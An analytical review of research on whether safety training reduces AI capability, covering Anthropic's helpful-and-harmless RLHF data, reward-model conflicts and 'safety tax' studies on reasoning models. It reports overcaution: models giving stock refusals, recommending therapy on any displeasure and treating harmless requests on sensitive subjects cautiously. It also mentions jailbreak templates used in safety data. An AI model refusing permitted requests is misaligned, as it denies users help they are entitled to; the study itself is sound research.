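The researchers used context distillation to train the first assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model, to behave as if every conversation began with Askell and colleagues' long prompt of sample conversations. In the second round, this model wrote several answers to each message, and a preference model trained on the first round chose which to show. In the third round, which lasted about five weeks, the crowdworkers talked to models that had already gone through RLHF. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new models on the combined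 data, and had the crowdworkers talk to those models.

The later rounds matter because a preference model is reliable only for answers of roughly the quality it was trained on. RLHF pushes an assistant towards answers that score higher than nearly everything in that data, where the scores are least reliable. Comparisons between two good answers make the scores more reliable in that range, but they are also harder to judge. The final preference model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the first round, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

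The two later rounds supplied about 63% of the helpfulness comparisons but less than 5% of the harmlessness comparisons. Staffing was also uneven. Around 30 selected workers, who were in daily contact with the researchers, regularly received the high-priority tasks. A larger second group worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming.

### Red-teamers picked the worse answer

In the helpfulness task, the worker's preferred answer became part of the conversation, so the conversation tended to improve, whereas red-teamers had to pick the more harmful answer, so their conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted the workers to exploit the models' weaknesses fully, which was useful for other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions of the red-teaming task, workers had also found it confusing to provoke a model while choosing its least harmful answer, which caused errors in the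 data.

For training, the researchers treated the answer the red-teamer had passed over as the better one. But it was only the less harmful of the two, and it often came late in a conversation that had already gone wrong. Bai and colleagues concluded that beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it.

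Good replies were rare in the data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the 42,000 answers marked as more harmless than the alternative. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the question or misunderstood it.

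This last group matters a lot for measuring how much safety tuning reduces capability. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models trained on these comparisons may learn to optimise for failure. If a safety-tuned variant then gives worse answers, this could be partly because its training rewarded incompetent answers, regardless of whether harmlessness itself makes a model less able.

The topics differed as well. The helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays. The red-teaming conversations were often about piracy, alcohol or relationships, contained many slurs and crime-related words, and used the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often. Bai and colleagues suggest that their preference models may first classify a conversation as one of the two kinds and then apply the standard for that kind. An assistant trained this way could learn to respond cautiously to certain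 subjects, even when a request about them is harmless.

### Stock replies to sensitive questions

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe they had over-optimised these models for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness.

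Their explanation is that a model can probably score very well on a red-teaming prompt by saying something like "I can't answer that." It only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being useful. When they tracked one model during training, its harmlessness score rose to the upper end of the range found in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness score stayed well inside the usual range. More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a flat refusal is hard to improve on if the only aim is to give the less harmful of two answers.

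The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning. But in the final online run, the model did not seem to get better at telling more harmless answers from less harmless ones, and they suspect the large share of helpfulness prompts was the cause. Adjusting the balance could produce models that avoided every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. So the size of the gap between the two variants depended partly on a setting the researchers chose.

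In the final comparison, crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of examples of good responses to harmful requests. They still expect some real tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and think caution may reduce performance at the margin.

Another test by Bai and colleagues suggests the opposite. They hired professional writers to write examples of good conversations, then asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' answers with those of the two assistants. The workers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time. If these preferences are consistent across pairings, the helpful and harmless assistant should beat the helpful-only one about 55% of the time on these prompts. Bai and colleagues presume that the writers' prompts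 differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations, and many of the writers' prompts were easy. Which assistant is more helpful seems to depend on what people ask.

The helpful-only assistant also had some training in avoiding harm. It started from the same context-distilled model, whose prompt was meant to make it harmless as well as helpful. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers that an assistant should politely refuse a highly inappropriate request. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a particular set of red-teaming data to a model already partly trained to avoid harm.

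### What the "alignment bonus" compares

The paper's best-known result is that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance". Bai and colleagues gave their models seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. The small models did worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained worked examples. The researchers call these improvements "alignment bonuses".

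But they compared the helpful and harmless models with base models, which had no RLHF of any kind. If HH stands for the helpful and harmless model and H for the helpful-only one, the bonus is

Y(HH) − Y(base) = [Y(H) − Y(base)] + [Y(HH) − Y(H)].

The first bracket is the effect of helpfulness training, and the second is the effect of adding harmlessness. Bai and colleagues report only the sum, so a bonus of four points could mean that helpfulness training added seven and harmlessness took away three, or that each added two.

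The appendices don't compare the two RLHF variants on benchmarks either. They break the scores down by test, but again only for RLHF models against base models. The rest covers training details, sample answers, the crowdworkers and the format of the tests. The comparison would only have required running the same seven tests on the helpful-only models, which already existed.

The results also suggest that the bonus has little to do with harmlessness. RLHF teaches a model to treat a question as something to answer. A base model can learn this from worked examples in the prompt, and the RLHF model's average advantage then disappears. The programming results are similar. RLHF improved the largest model's score on a test of writing Python functions, even when the researchers chose the best sampling settings for each model. But the version without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF version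 when its prompt included a description of a good assistant and a couple of coding examples.

### The experiments with better controls

Bai and colleagues ran a fairer comparison for a different question, whether the online data made better assistants. Their first answer was open to doubt because the online model had about 20% more data and better training settings. So they trained two more assistants, both for helpfulness only and with identical settings. One was trained on about 44,000 first-round comparisons, and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second.

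The two assistants had the same intended values and the same quantity of data, so the better data must have made the difference. The harmlessness data lacked almost exactly this improvement. Nobody ran the equivalent experiment for harmlessness, with red-teaming also going through all three rounds and workers picking the best reply. The existing experiment doesn't show how much of the gap better harmlessness data would have closed, but it makes data quality hard to dismiss as minor.

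In a second experiment, the researchers trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%; the rest were about helpfulness. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse on the other kind than the roughly 50% expected from a model that had learned nothing about it, so the two sets of preferences oppose each other. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the researchers instead made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest.

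This design equalises the quantity of data but not its quality, since nearly all the harmlessness comparisons still came from the first round. Each harmlessness comparison also replaces a helpfulness one. That probably matters less, because halving the data lowers a preference model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, according to a formula Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results (assuming the formula uses the natural logarithm).

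They also tested whether unrelated data would cause the same trouble by mixing the helpful and harmless comparisons with comparisons of text summaries. Large preference models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Mixing two kinds of data is therefore not enough to cause a conflict, so what models learn from the helpful and harmless comparisons must matter.

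All of this concerns preference models, and a preference model's accuracy doesn't measure an assistant's ability. A preference model only chooses between two answers that something else has written. Its accuracy also depends on how similar the two answers are, which is why the figure fell as the data improved. Training with an accurate preference model can still produce a poor assistant. During RLHF, the preference model's scores predicted much larger gains in helpfulness than the crowdworkers saw. In one test, the preference models scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections well above an honest admission of ignorance. A preference model can lose a point of accuracy without making the assistant any worse at mathematics.

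### The argument for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on this paper and the comparison of GPT-4 with its base model. It quotes Bai and colleagues' conclusion that their methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models", and their remark that behaving in an aligned way is "just another capability". It argues that RLHF makes models both safer and better at their tasks, and that the leading laboratories probably use it because they need it to compete, not out of concern about catastrophe. If researchers could find more techniques like this, companies would adopt them out of self-interest, and the most capable systems would also tend to be the safer ones.

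The objection to the GPT-4 comparison applies here too, since the relevant alternative is RLHF without harmlessness training. The post's reply to the commenter who raised it distinguished techniques that can serve either safety or capability, depending on their use, from techniques that inherently improve both, and put RLHF in the second group. The reply also called it a stretch to count a refusal to do something bad as a missing capability, since RLHF changes so much else about a model.

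They are right that RLHF as a whole makes models more useful. If alignment includes helpfulness, as it does for Askell and colleagues, then the bonus is an alignment bonus by definition. But the commercial part of the argument doesn't apply to harmlessness. Competition gives companies a reason to make models useful, and they can do that with RLHF while leaving out the red-teaming data, which is roughly what Anthropic did to make its helpful-only assistant.

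The commenter did concede that people who judge answers without special instructions will probably reward both usefulness and decency, so separating the two takes extra work. They mix easily. For example, Anthropic's instructions asked for polite refusals even in the helpfulness task. A purely helpful model might therefore take more effort to develop, but that is not a claim about its test scores.

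### Separate and mixed preference models in 2026

More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, directly compared training with and without the harmlessness data, though again only for preference models, also called reward models. They used the public version of Anthropic's data, which has about 161,000 comparisons. From each of six small language models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of the newer SmolLM2), they trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed preference model, each with three random seeds, for 54 models in total. They then tested how often each model picked the right answer on 17 helpfulness tasks, including chat, mathematics and following instructions, and on 8 safety tasks.

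The table gives their average results, in per cent, for all six starting models and for the largest SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training data | Helpfulness, all six | Safety, all six | Helpfulness, largest SmolLM2 | Safety, largest SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 51.3 | 30.5 | 58.3 | 32.1 |
| Harmless only | 43.9 | 70.8 | 41.2 | 72.5 |
| Both | 50.3 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 |

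Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than specialised ones. On average, though, adding the harmlessness data lowered the helpfulness score by only about one point, while adding the helpfulness data lowered the safety score by about ten. In the SmolLM2 family, the safety loss shrank from 18.6 points in the smallest model to 8.3 in the middle one and 0.4 in the largest. This fits what Bai and colleagues found about size, although the loss did not shrink steadily across the three GPT-2 models.

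Tanwar and Atanasova also report that when at least one specialised model chose correctly, the mixed models also chose correctly only about 57% of the time for helpfulness and 62% for safety. These figures sound worse than they are. If a task has two possible answers and the two specialised models always disagree, one of them is always right. The share of correct choices that the mixed model keeps is then its own accuracy, so it could keep all of them only by making no mistakes.

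They also looked for the source of the conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons most active in the helpful-only and harmless-only models were the same, compared with about 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered safety scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the two specialised models into the mixed model tended to push its safety results in opposite directions, but had almost no effect on the helpfulness tasks. Helpfulness and safety training seem to compete for the same parts of a small network, which could explain why a larger one has less trouble learning both.

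The study's models were trained on different amounts of data. By Chehbouni and colleagues' count, helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the public dataset, so the helpful-only models had roughly 118,000 comparisons, the harmless-only models had 43,000, and the mixed models had both sets. A shortage of data can't explain why a mixed model does worse, since it was trained on everything the specialised models were. But the imbalance may well explain why safety fell more than helpfulness. The study also lacks a control that replaces the red-teaming comparisons with an equal number of neutral ones.

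On one set of mathematics problems, the helpful-only and mixed models scored about the same, 39.8% and 40.1%. On another, which pairs a human solution with an incorrect one written by a language model, the mixed models led by 78.9% to 71.6%, and they were ahead for all six starting models. This lead probably doesn't show that harmlessness training improves mathematical judgement, because with mixed training the smallest SmolLM2 scored 94% on this test and the largest only 54%. The test probably rewards something other than mathematics, such as a preference for the way people write.

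The 36 harmless-only and mixed models were also affected by the peculiarities of the 2022 red-teaming data, including the many comparisons that ranked a failed answer above a harmful one. Other models probably are too. In October 2026 people were still downloading the dataset more than 28,000 times a month, and Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 500 public reward models trained on it.

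## Do safety examples hurt reasoning because of what they teach or how they are written?

Published experiments suggest that safety examples hurt reasoning mostly because of how they are written. Reasoning models often get worse at mathematics and science after learning from examples of refusals, but the loss shrinks a great deal, and sometimes disappears, when researchers keep the refusals and change their wording or author. None of these experiments changes only the form of the examples, so part of the loss may still come from what they teach.

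### The experiment that named the safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each copy was trained for five passes on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every question has the same reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second set is a sample from SafeChain. Its traces, generated by a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, run to several paragraphs and vary with the question.

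They then tested the models on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they counted how many of 1,000 new harmful prompts received a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model behind s1.1-32B | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
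| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal lowered the average by 30.9 points, so the model scored below the ordinary chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

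DirectRefusal made the model safer than SafeChain did and harmed its reasoning more, which is consistent with safety itself harming reasoning. But the two sets also differ in form. Over five passes, a model trained on DirectRefusal is trained 5,000 times to skip its reasoning, while a model trained on SafeChain keeps writing long traces. With only these two sets, we can't tell whether the DirectRefusal model reasons worse because it learned to refuse more firmly or because it learned to stop thinking.

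Results from two other models make the loss look less like a tradeoff for safety. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost only one point, or two of GPQA's 198 questions. Because SafeChain's traces also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, Huang and colleagues conjectured that examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. They add that SafeChain improved the second model's safety only modestly, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

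### The missing comparison

The experiment needs a third training set of 1,000 harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers and the same short sentence as every trace. If training on this set lowered mathematics scores as much as DirectRefusal did, the fixed trace would be the cause, and if scores did not fall, the refusals would be. No published study appears to have compared such a set with a safety set, but two come close.

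Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers explained the chemistry but had no separate reasoning trace. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on chemistry, programming and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and recorded how often each model still wrote a complete trace.

After training on harmless chemistry examples that all had empty traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell to 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a trace, so its accuracy on the remaining problems must have been about (80 − 0.6 × 98) / 0.4 = 53%. The model could still do the mathematics when it reasoned first, but the training had made it less likely to reason first.

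Whether a model stopped writing reasoning traces depended on details unrelated to values. A Llama model kept its traces on all the GSM8K problems when the training examples contained an empty trace, but on only 58% when the examples left out the trace and its markers. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern, keeping more of its traces when the markers were left out. A fourth model, Nemotron-7B, stopped writing traces for chemistry but kept them for GSM8K with both formats.

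Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the empty trace in the examples but ignoring it when calculating the model's error, so that training no longer taught the model to leave its trace blank. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept most of their traces in mathematics and programming, with little change in accuracy. Doing the same with DirectRefusal's fixed sentence would be an easy way to find out how much damage that sentence does.

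The other study, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), used a model that handles images as well as text. One experiment extended the model's training on mostly easy problems until its traces shrank from an average of 416 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning tasks to a nearly fixed template of about ten. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points on reasoning tasks, but by only 2.6 points on tasks that mainly require looking at a picture. The extra training may have done some harm of its own, but the difference suggests that the missing reasoning mattered most.

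So a model can lose a lot of accuracy because it stops reasoning, even if it learns nothing about harm. We can't tell from these studies how much of DirectRefusal's 31-point loss happened this way, because they used different models and training.

### The same harmful requests with different traces

A second approach holds the harmful requests fixed and varies the responses. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, built a pool of prompts by combining each of 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, which are wrappers meant to trick a model into complying. Every training set had 1,000 safe responses to prompts from this pool, and the sets differed only in the style of those responses. Each set also had the same kind of supplement of 100 harmless questions with full reasoning.

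The table averages their results over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning score is the mean of two mathematics tests and a programming test, and the last column gives the share of attacks that produced an unsafe answer.

| Traces in the safety examples | Reasoning | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| Long, from DeepSeek-R1 with instructions to refuse firmly | 62.7 | 5.7 |
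| Short, from GPT-4o | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| A checklist of harm categories | 64.1 | 4.2 |
| Empty, followed by one fixed refusal | 56.0 | 31.5 |

On average, models trained on empty traces learned to refuse least well and lost the most reasoning ability, the opposite of what we'd expect if learning to refuse were what damaged reasoning. This was clearest in the 32-billion-parameter model, where empty traces lowered the reasoning score from 73.5 to 54.4 and left 26.7% of attacks successful, while the checklist left reasoning at 74.8 and only 2.7% of attacks successful. The pattern didn't hold for every model. Empty traces made Qwen3-14B very safe but also 13 points worse at reasoning, and they neither helped nor hurt the smallest model.

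The subjects affected also differed between models. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points on programming and almost nothing on mathematics, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost 40 points on MATH500 and gained slightly on programming. Each model probably stopped reasoning, or stopped presenting its answer properly, on certain kinds of prompt. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably have lowered each model's scores in both subjects.

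On average, short traces lower reasoning scores slightly less than long ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain DirectRefusal's effect either. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, using brief three-step traces in which the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful, and then either stops or solves the problem. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained on its outputs), DirectRefusal lowered the average score in mathematics and programming from 72.6 to 55.8, while the three-step traces lowered it to 69.5. Harmful responses fell from 82.2% to 6.8% with DirectRefusal and to 14.3% with the three-step traces. A thousand SafeChain examples lowered the score more than the three-step traces did, to 67.1, and reduced harmful responses only to 71.3%.

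The researchers then removed one step at a time and retrained two models. Removing the sentence that judges the request, which expresses the values more directly than anything else in the examples, more than doubled harmful responses in both models but changed their reasoning scores by only +2.0 and −0.4 points. Removing the step after the judgement lowered one model's score by 4.8 points, and removing the opening restatement lowered the other's by 3.5. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so chance may explain differences of this size. Still, these results don't suggest that the moral judgement is what hurts reasoning.

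### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Huang's conjecture about familiar text led to a direct test. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, asked s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, to restate safety examples in its own words before training on them. The model rewrote each trace and each answer separately. Where a rewrite ran on too long or commented on the task of rewriting, the researchers went back to the original text. They compared the two versions on three datasets:

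- DirectRefusal, with its single fixed trace.
- STAR-1, with long traces from DeepSeek-R1 that cite safety policies.
- R1-ACT, an earlier dataset by In and colleagues that also has a three-step structure.

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The share of the reasoning loss that rewriting removed is (rewritten − original) / (57.8 − original), where "original" and "rewritten" are the average reasoning scores after training on each version of the safety examples. For DirectRefusal, rewriting removed 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost, or about 77%.

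| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Loss removed | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 | 98.4 |

DirectRefusal probably had the most to gain from rewriting because its original traces are all identical. In the example Xie and colleagues print, the rewritten trace is "For safety, I must not answer this question," which is only two words longer than the original. If that example is typical, the model recovered most of its reasoning while still learning from one-sentence traces, and the improvement came from more familiar or more varied wording.

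STAR-1's traces were already varied and came from a reasoning model, so there was less to fix. Rewriting may have made them less natural. In the printed example, the original trace reads like someone thinking aloud about what the user wants, while the rewritten one is a terse summary with labels for the decision and the plan. A model may write differently when it restates existing reasoning than when it reasons through a problem itself.

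R1-ACT's harmful examples, about 90% of the dataset, end after the reasoning trace without giving an answer, and rewriting did not change this. A model that learned to do the same on other prompts would fail any test. After training on the original R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. Many of its responses presumably contained no answer that the grader could recognise. However, In and colleagues reported that leaving out the answers caused no such trouble in their own models.

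#### What else rewriting changes

When a model rewrites an example, the text may become longer, clearer or less strict, as well as more familiar. In the printed DirectRefusal example, the rewritten answer also includes suggestions for legal ways to make money online and a comment that these can be profitable. The model trained on the rewritten answers was also somewhat easier to trick. Its safety score on WildJailbreak, a test with disguised harmful requests, was 91.2%, compared with 98.8% after training on the original examples. In a repeat with s1.1-32B, that score fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, and rewriting removed about 61% of the reasoning loss.

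Milder refusals could therefore explain some of the recovered reasoning, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the smaller model recovered 77% of the reasoning loss while keeping about 95% of DirectRefusal's average safety gain. With STAR-1, rewriting improved reasoning slightly and cut harmful answers on another test from 17.1% to 4.8%.

With the rewritten examples, the three models still scored 9 to 16 points lower on reasoning than before training. At most, the study can attribute this remaining drop to value content, and even that is probably an overestimate. Five passes over a thousand examples on any narrow subject might have lowered scores by several points, and Xie and colleagues did not test this with rewritten harmless examples. When they instead trained only a small set of added weights (see the next section), rewritten DirectRefusal examples brought safety to 98.7%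 and left reasoning at 59.2%, slightly above where it started.

#### Does distance from the model's own writing predict the loss?

Xie and colleagues also tried to show that the loss grows as a model's writing moves further from its original style. They had the original model and the fine-tuned versions solve MATH500 problems, then scored how similar the solutions were in wording and meaning. As they raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, similarity declined and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and replaced more of the originals with rewritten examples, most similarity scores increased and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

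In the paper that reported the first of these results, ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. The model therefore learned most of what the examples teach about refusing from the first ten, but much of the damage to its reasoning came later.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xie and colleagues measured similarity on solutions to mathematics problems. The original model solved 81% of the problems, so any fine-tuned model that gets many of them wrong will have written different solutions, whatever caused the errors. A better test would measure how unfamiliar the safety examples are to the model before training and check whether that predicts the loss in reasoning.

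Both experiments appear to include a model trained on 600 original DirectRefusal examples, but its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If the setups were the same, chance alone can move a score by more than 12 points. Variation of that size wouldn't explain the 30-point recovery with DirectRefusal, but it could explain the 3.4-point recovery with STAR-1.

#### Odd starting scores

Some of the starting scores in the rewriting study are surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model included for reference, got 19.2% on MATH500 but 60.4% on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B got 28.7%, half the chat model's 57.4%. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and limited each reasoning trace and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens.

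The token limit is unlikely to explain the chat model's score, since that model doesn't write long traces. The format of its answers is a more likely cause. A larger version of the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 65.2% on MATH500 in *Safety Tax*, but *s1* (2025), the paper that introduced the s1 models, reports 84.0%. Its scores on AIME24 and GPQA were also about nine or ten points lower in *Safety Tax*. The token limit is a more plausible cause of s1.1-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, because a reasoning model that runs out of tokens never reaches its answer. But s1.1-7B scored 81.4% on MATH500 under the same limit, so the limit would have to affect MMLU-Pro much more. Answers without a recognisable option letter may also have lowered its MMLU-Pro score.

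DirectRefusal teaches a reasoning model to write more like a chat model, with little or no reasoning trace. If the scoring marks down chat models for their format, it may mark down these models too, and some of the measured loss in reasoning would then be correct answers that the grader missed. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the shares of the loss removed to about 80%, 34% and 58%, so the order of the three datasets doesn't depend on that test. There is no similar way to correct MATH500. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues, it scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 48.8% in the earlier study. The two models scored the same on GPQA.

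### Models that write their own safety examples

A model can also write refusals from scratch instead of rewriting someone else's. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models the prompts from SafeChain. They prefixed each harmful prompt with a statement that it was harmful and an instruction to refuse it, and left harmless prompts unchanged. They used a separate safety model to filter out unsafe responses, then fine-tuned each model on its own remaining responses, with the added text removed from the prompts.

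They justify the method with a formula that separates the two possible costs in this section's question. For a given prompt, let p be the model's distribution over possible responses, α the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution that remains after discarding the responses that fail. If r is any distribution of training responses that all pass, then

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

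KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the smallest change that can make the model pass the filter every time. If the model properly refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, this term is about 3.0. For a harmless prompt on which 98% of its responses pass, it is 0.02. The second term is any further change, which depends on how the responses are written. It is zero only if the responses are the model's own passing responses in their natural proportions. Responses written by an outside author increase this term on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The instruction to refuse also increases it, because it alters which safe responses the model tends to give.

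The formula describes changes on the training prompts, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't by itself guarantee good reasoning elsewhere. In their tests on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average reasoning accuracy rose by about 1.1 points after training on self-written examples and fell by about 1.5 after training on SafeChain. The self-written examples also made every model safer than SafeChain did. Part of the accuracy gain is suspect because Qwen3-8B's starting score on GPQA was probably too low. The model improved by about nine points with self-written examples, but it also improved by seven to eleven with each of the five other methods. The lack of any large loss from self-written examples is more believable, since the largest was about one point.

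One experiment by Lee and colleagues changes little except which model wrote the safety examples. Qwen3-1.7B and a model of similar size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each wrote examples by the same method, and each was then trained on the other's. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning, compared with about half a point after training on its own examples. The R1-distilled model is a weaker reasoner, so some of the loss could come from imitating worse work. But Qwen3-1.7B fell from 64.9% to about 42%, well below the R1-distilled model's 53.8%, and imitating a weaker reasoner can't easily explain scoring below it. Both models were asked for safe responses to the same prompts, so a difference in how they write seems to have caused a loss of over 20 points.

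They also measured unfamiliarity before training, which the similarity tests in the rewriting study did not do. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step when it predicts the text. For Qwen3-1.7B, self-written examples had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1 had 7.35. Yet training on STAR-1 did not lower that model's reasoning score, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%. Evidently, unfamiliar text does not always harm reasoning, and perplexity alone is a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

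In another experiment, Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from the self-written refusals but kept them in the harmless examples. The largest R1-distilled model's reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model became less safe. Qwen3-0.6B lost two points in reasoning but became slightly safer. The refusals were the same in both versions, so the drop of a few points came from removing the reasoning before them. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's learned behavior, but they haven't tested this.

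### The same refusals, at very different costs

Training on DirectRefusal reduces reasoning accuracy by very different amounts in similar models, even when it makes them about equally safe. If what the examples teach determined the loss, those amounts should be similar. The figures below are changes in average reasoning accuracy, and the tests differ somewhat between studies.

| Model | Study | Change after DirectRefusal |
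|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | −39.3 |
| s1.1-32B | Huang and colleagues | −30.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | In and colleagues | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Lee and colleagues | −1.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | In and colleagues | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | +1.9 |

Some of the reasoning losses are small because the model learned little from the safety examples. In Lee and colleagues' version of the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful responses on one test fell only from 57.0% to 52.3%. But the 32-billion-parameter model in In and colleagues' study lost just a third of a point on reasoning, even though its harmful responses fell from 82.5% to 6.7%. Huang and colleagues had found a 15-point loss for the same model, but on GPQA, which In and colleagues didn't use.

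STAR-1's results show the same spread. Training on it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17.1 points, but in three studies of the R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model the drop was 4.0 points (Sun and colleagues), 1.4 (In and colleagues) and 1.0 (Lee and colleagues). The examples were the same, so the differences must come from the models, the tests or the training. Training is a strong candidate, because Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this avoids the safety tax.

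## Did both variants get the same training and tuning?

In published comparisons, the two variants rarely get the same training and tuning, and a difference in either can produce a gap of several points. They can differ in the number of training steps, the order of training stages, how far they moved from the starting model, and how many settings their developers tried before choosing a version to report. Matching them on one of these doesn't match them on the others.

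### Training steps and movement

The amount of training is fairly easy to match. It can be measured in steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights. Five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of eight take 625 steps. Lee and colleagues, for example, compared training on their self-written safety examples with SafePath, a method that teaches a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a reminder to think about safety. SafePath normally uses fewer examples, so they retrained it on their own set of prompts. It still gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time, against 4.5% for their method, so the difference in data size couldn't explain their method's advantage.

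Two models can train for the same number of steps and still change by very different amounts, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on how unexpected the examples are. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards each word in an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A word with a probability of 0.99 produces a push of 0.01, and a word with a probability of 0.1 produces a push of 0.9. Common training algorithms rescale these pushes, so the models won't differ ninetyfold in how much they change, but unfamiliar examples will usually change a model more.

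Researchers often measure this movement by the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) is the trained model's probability, then

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)],

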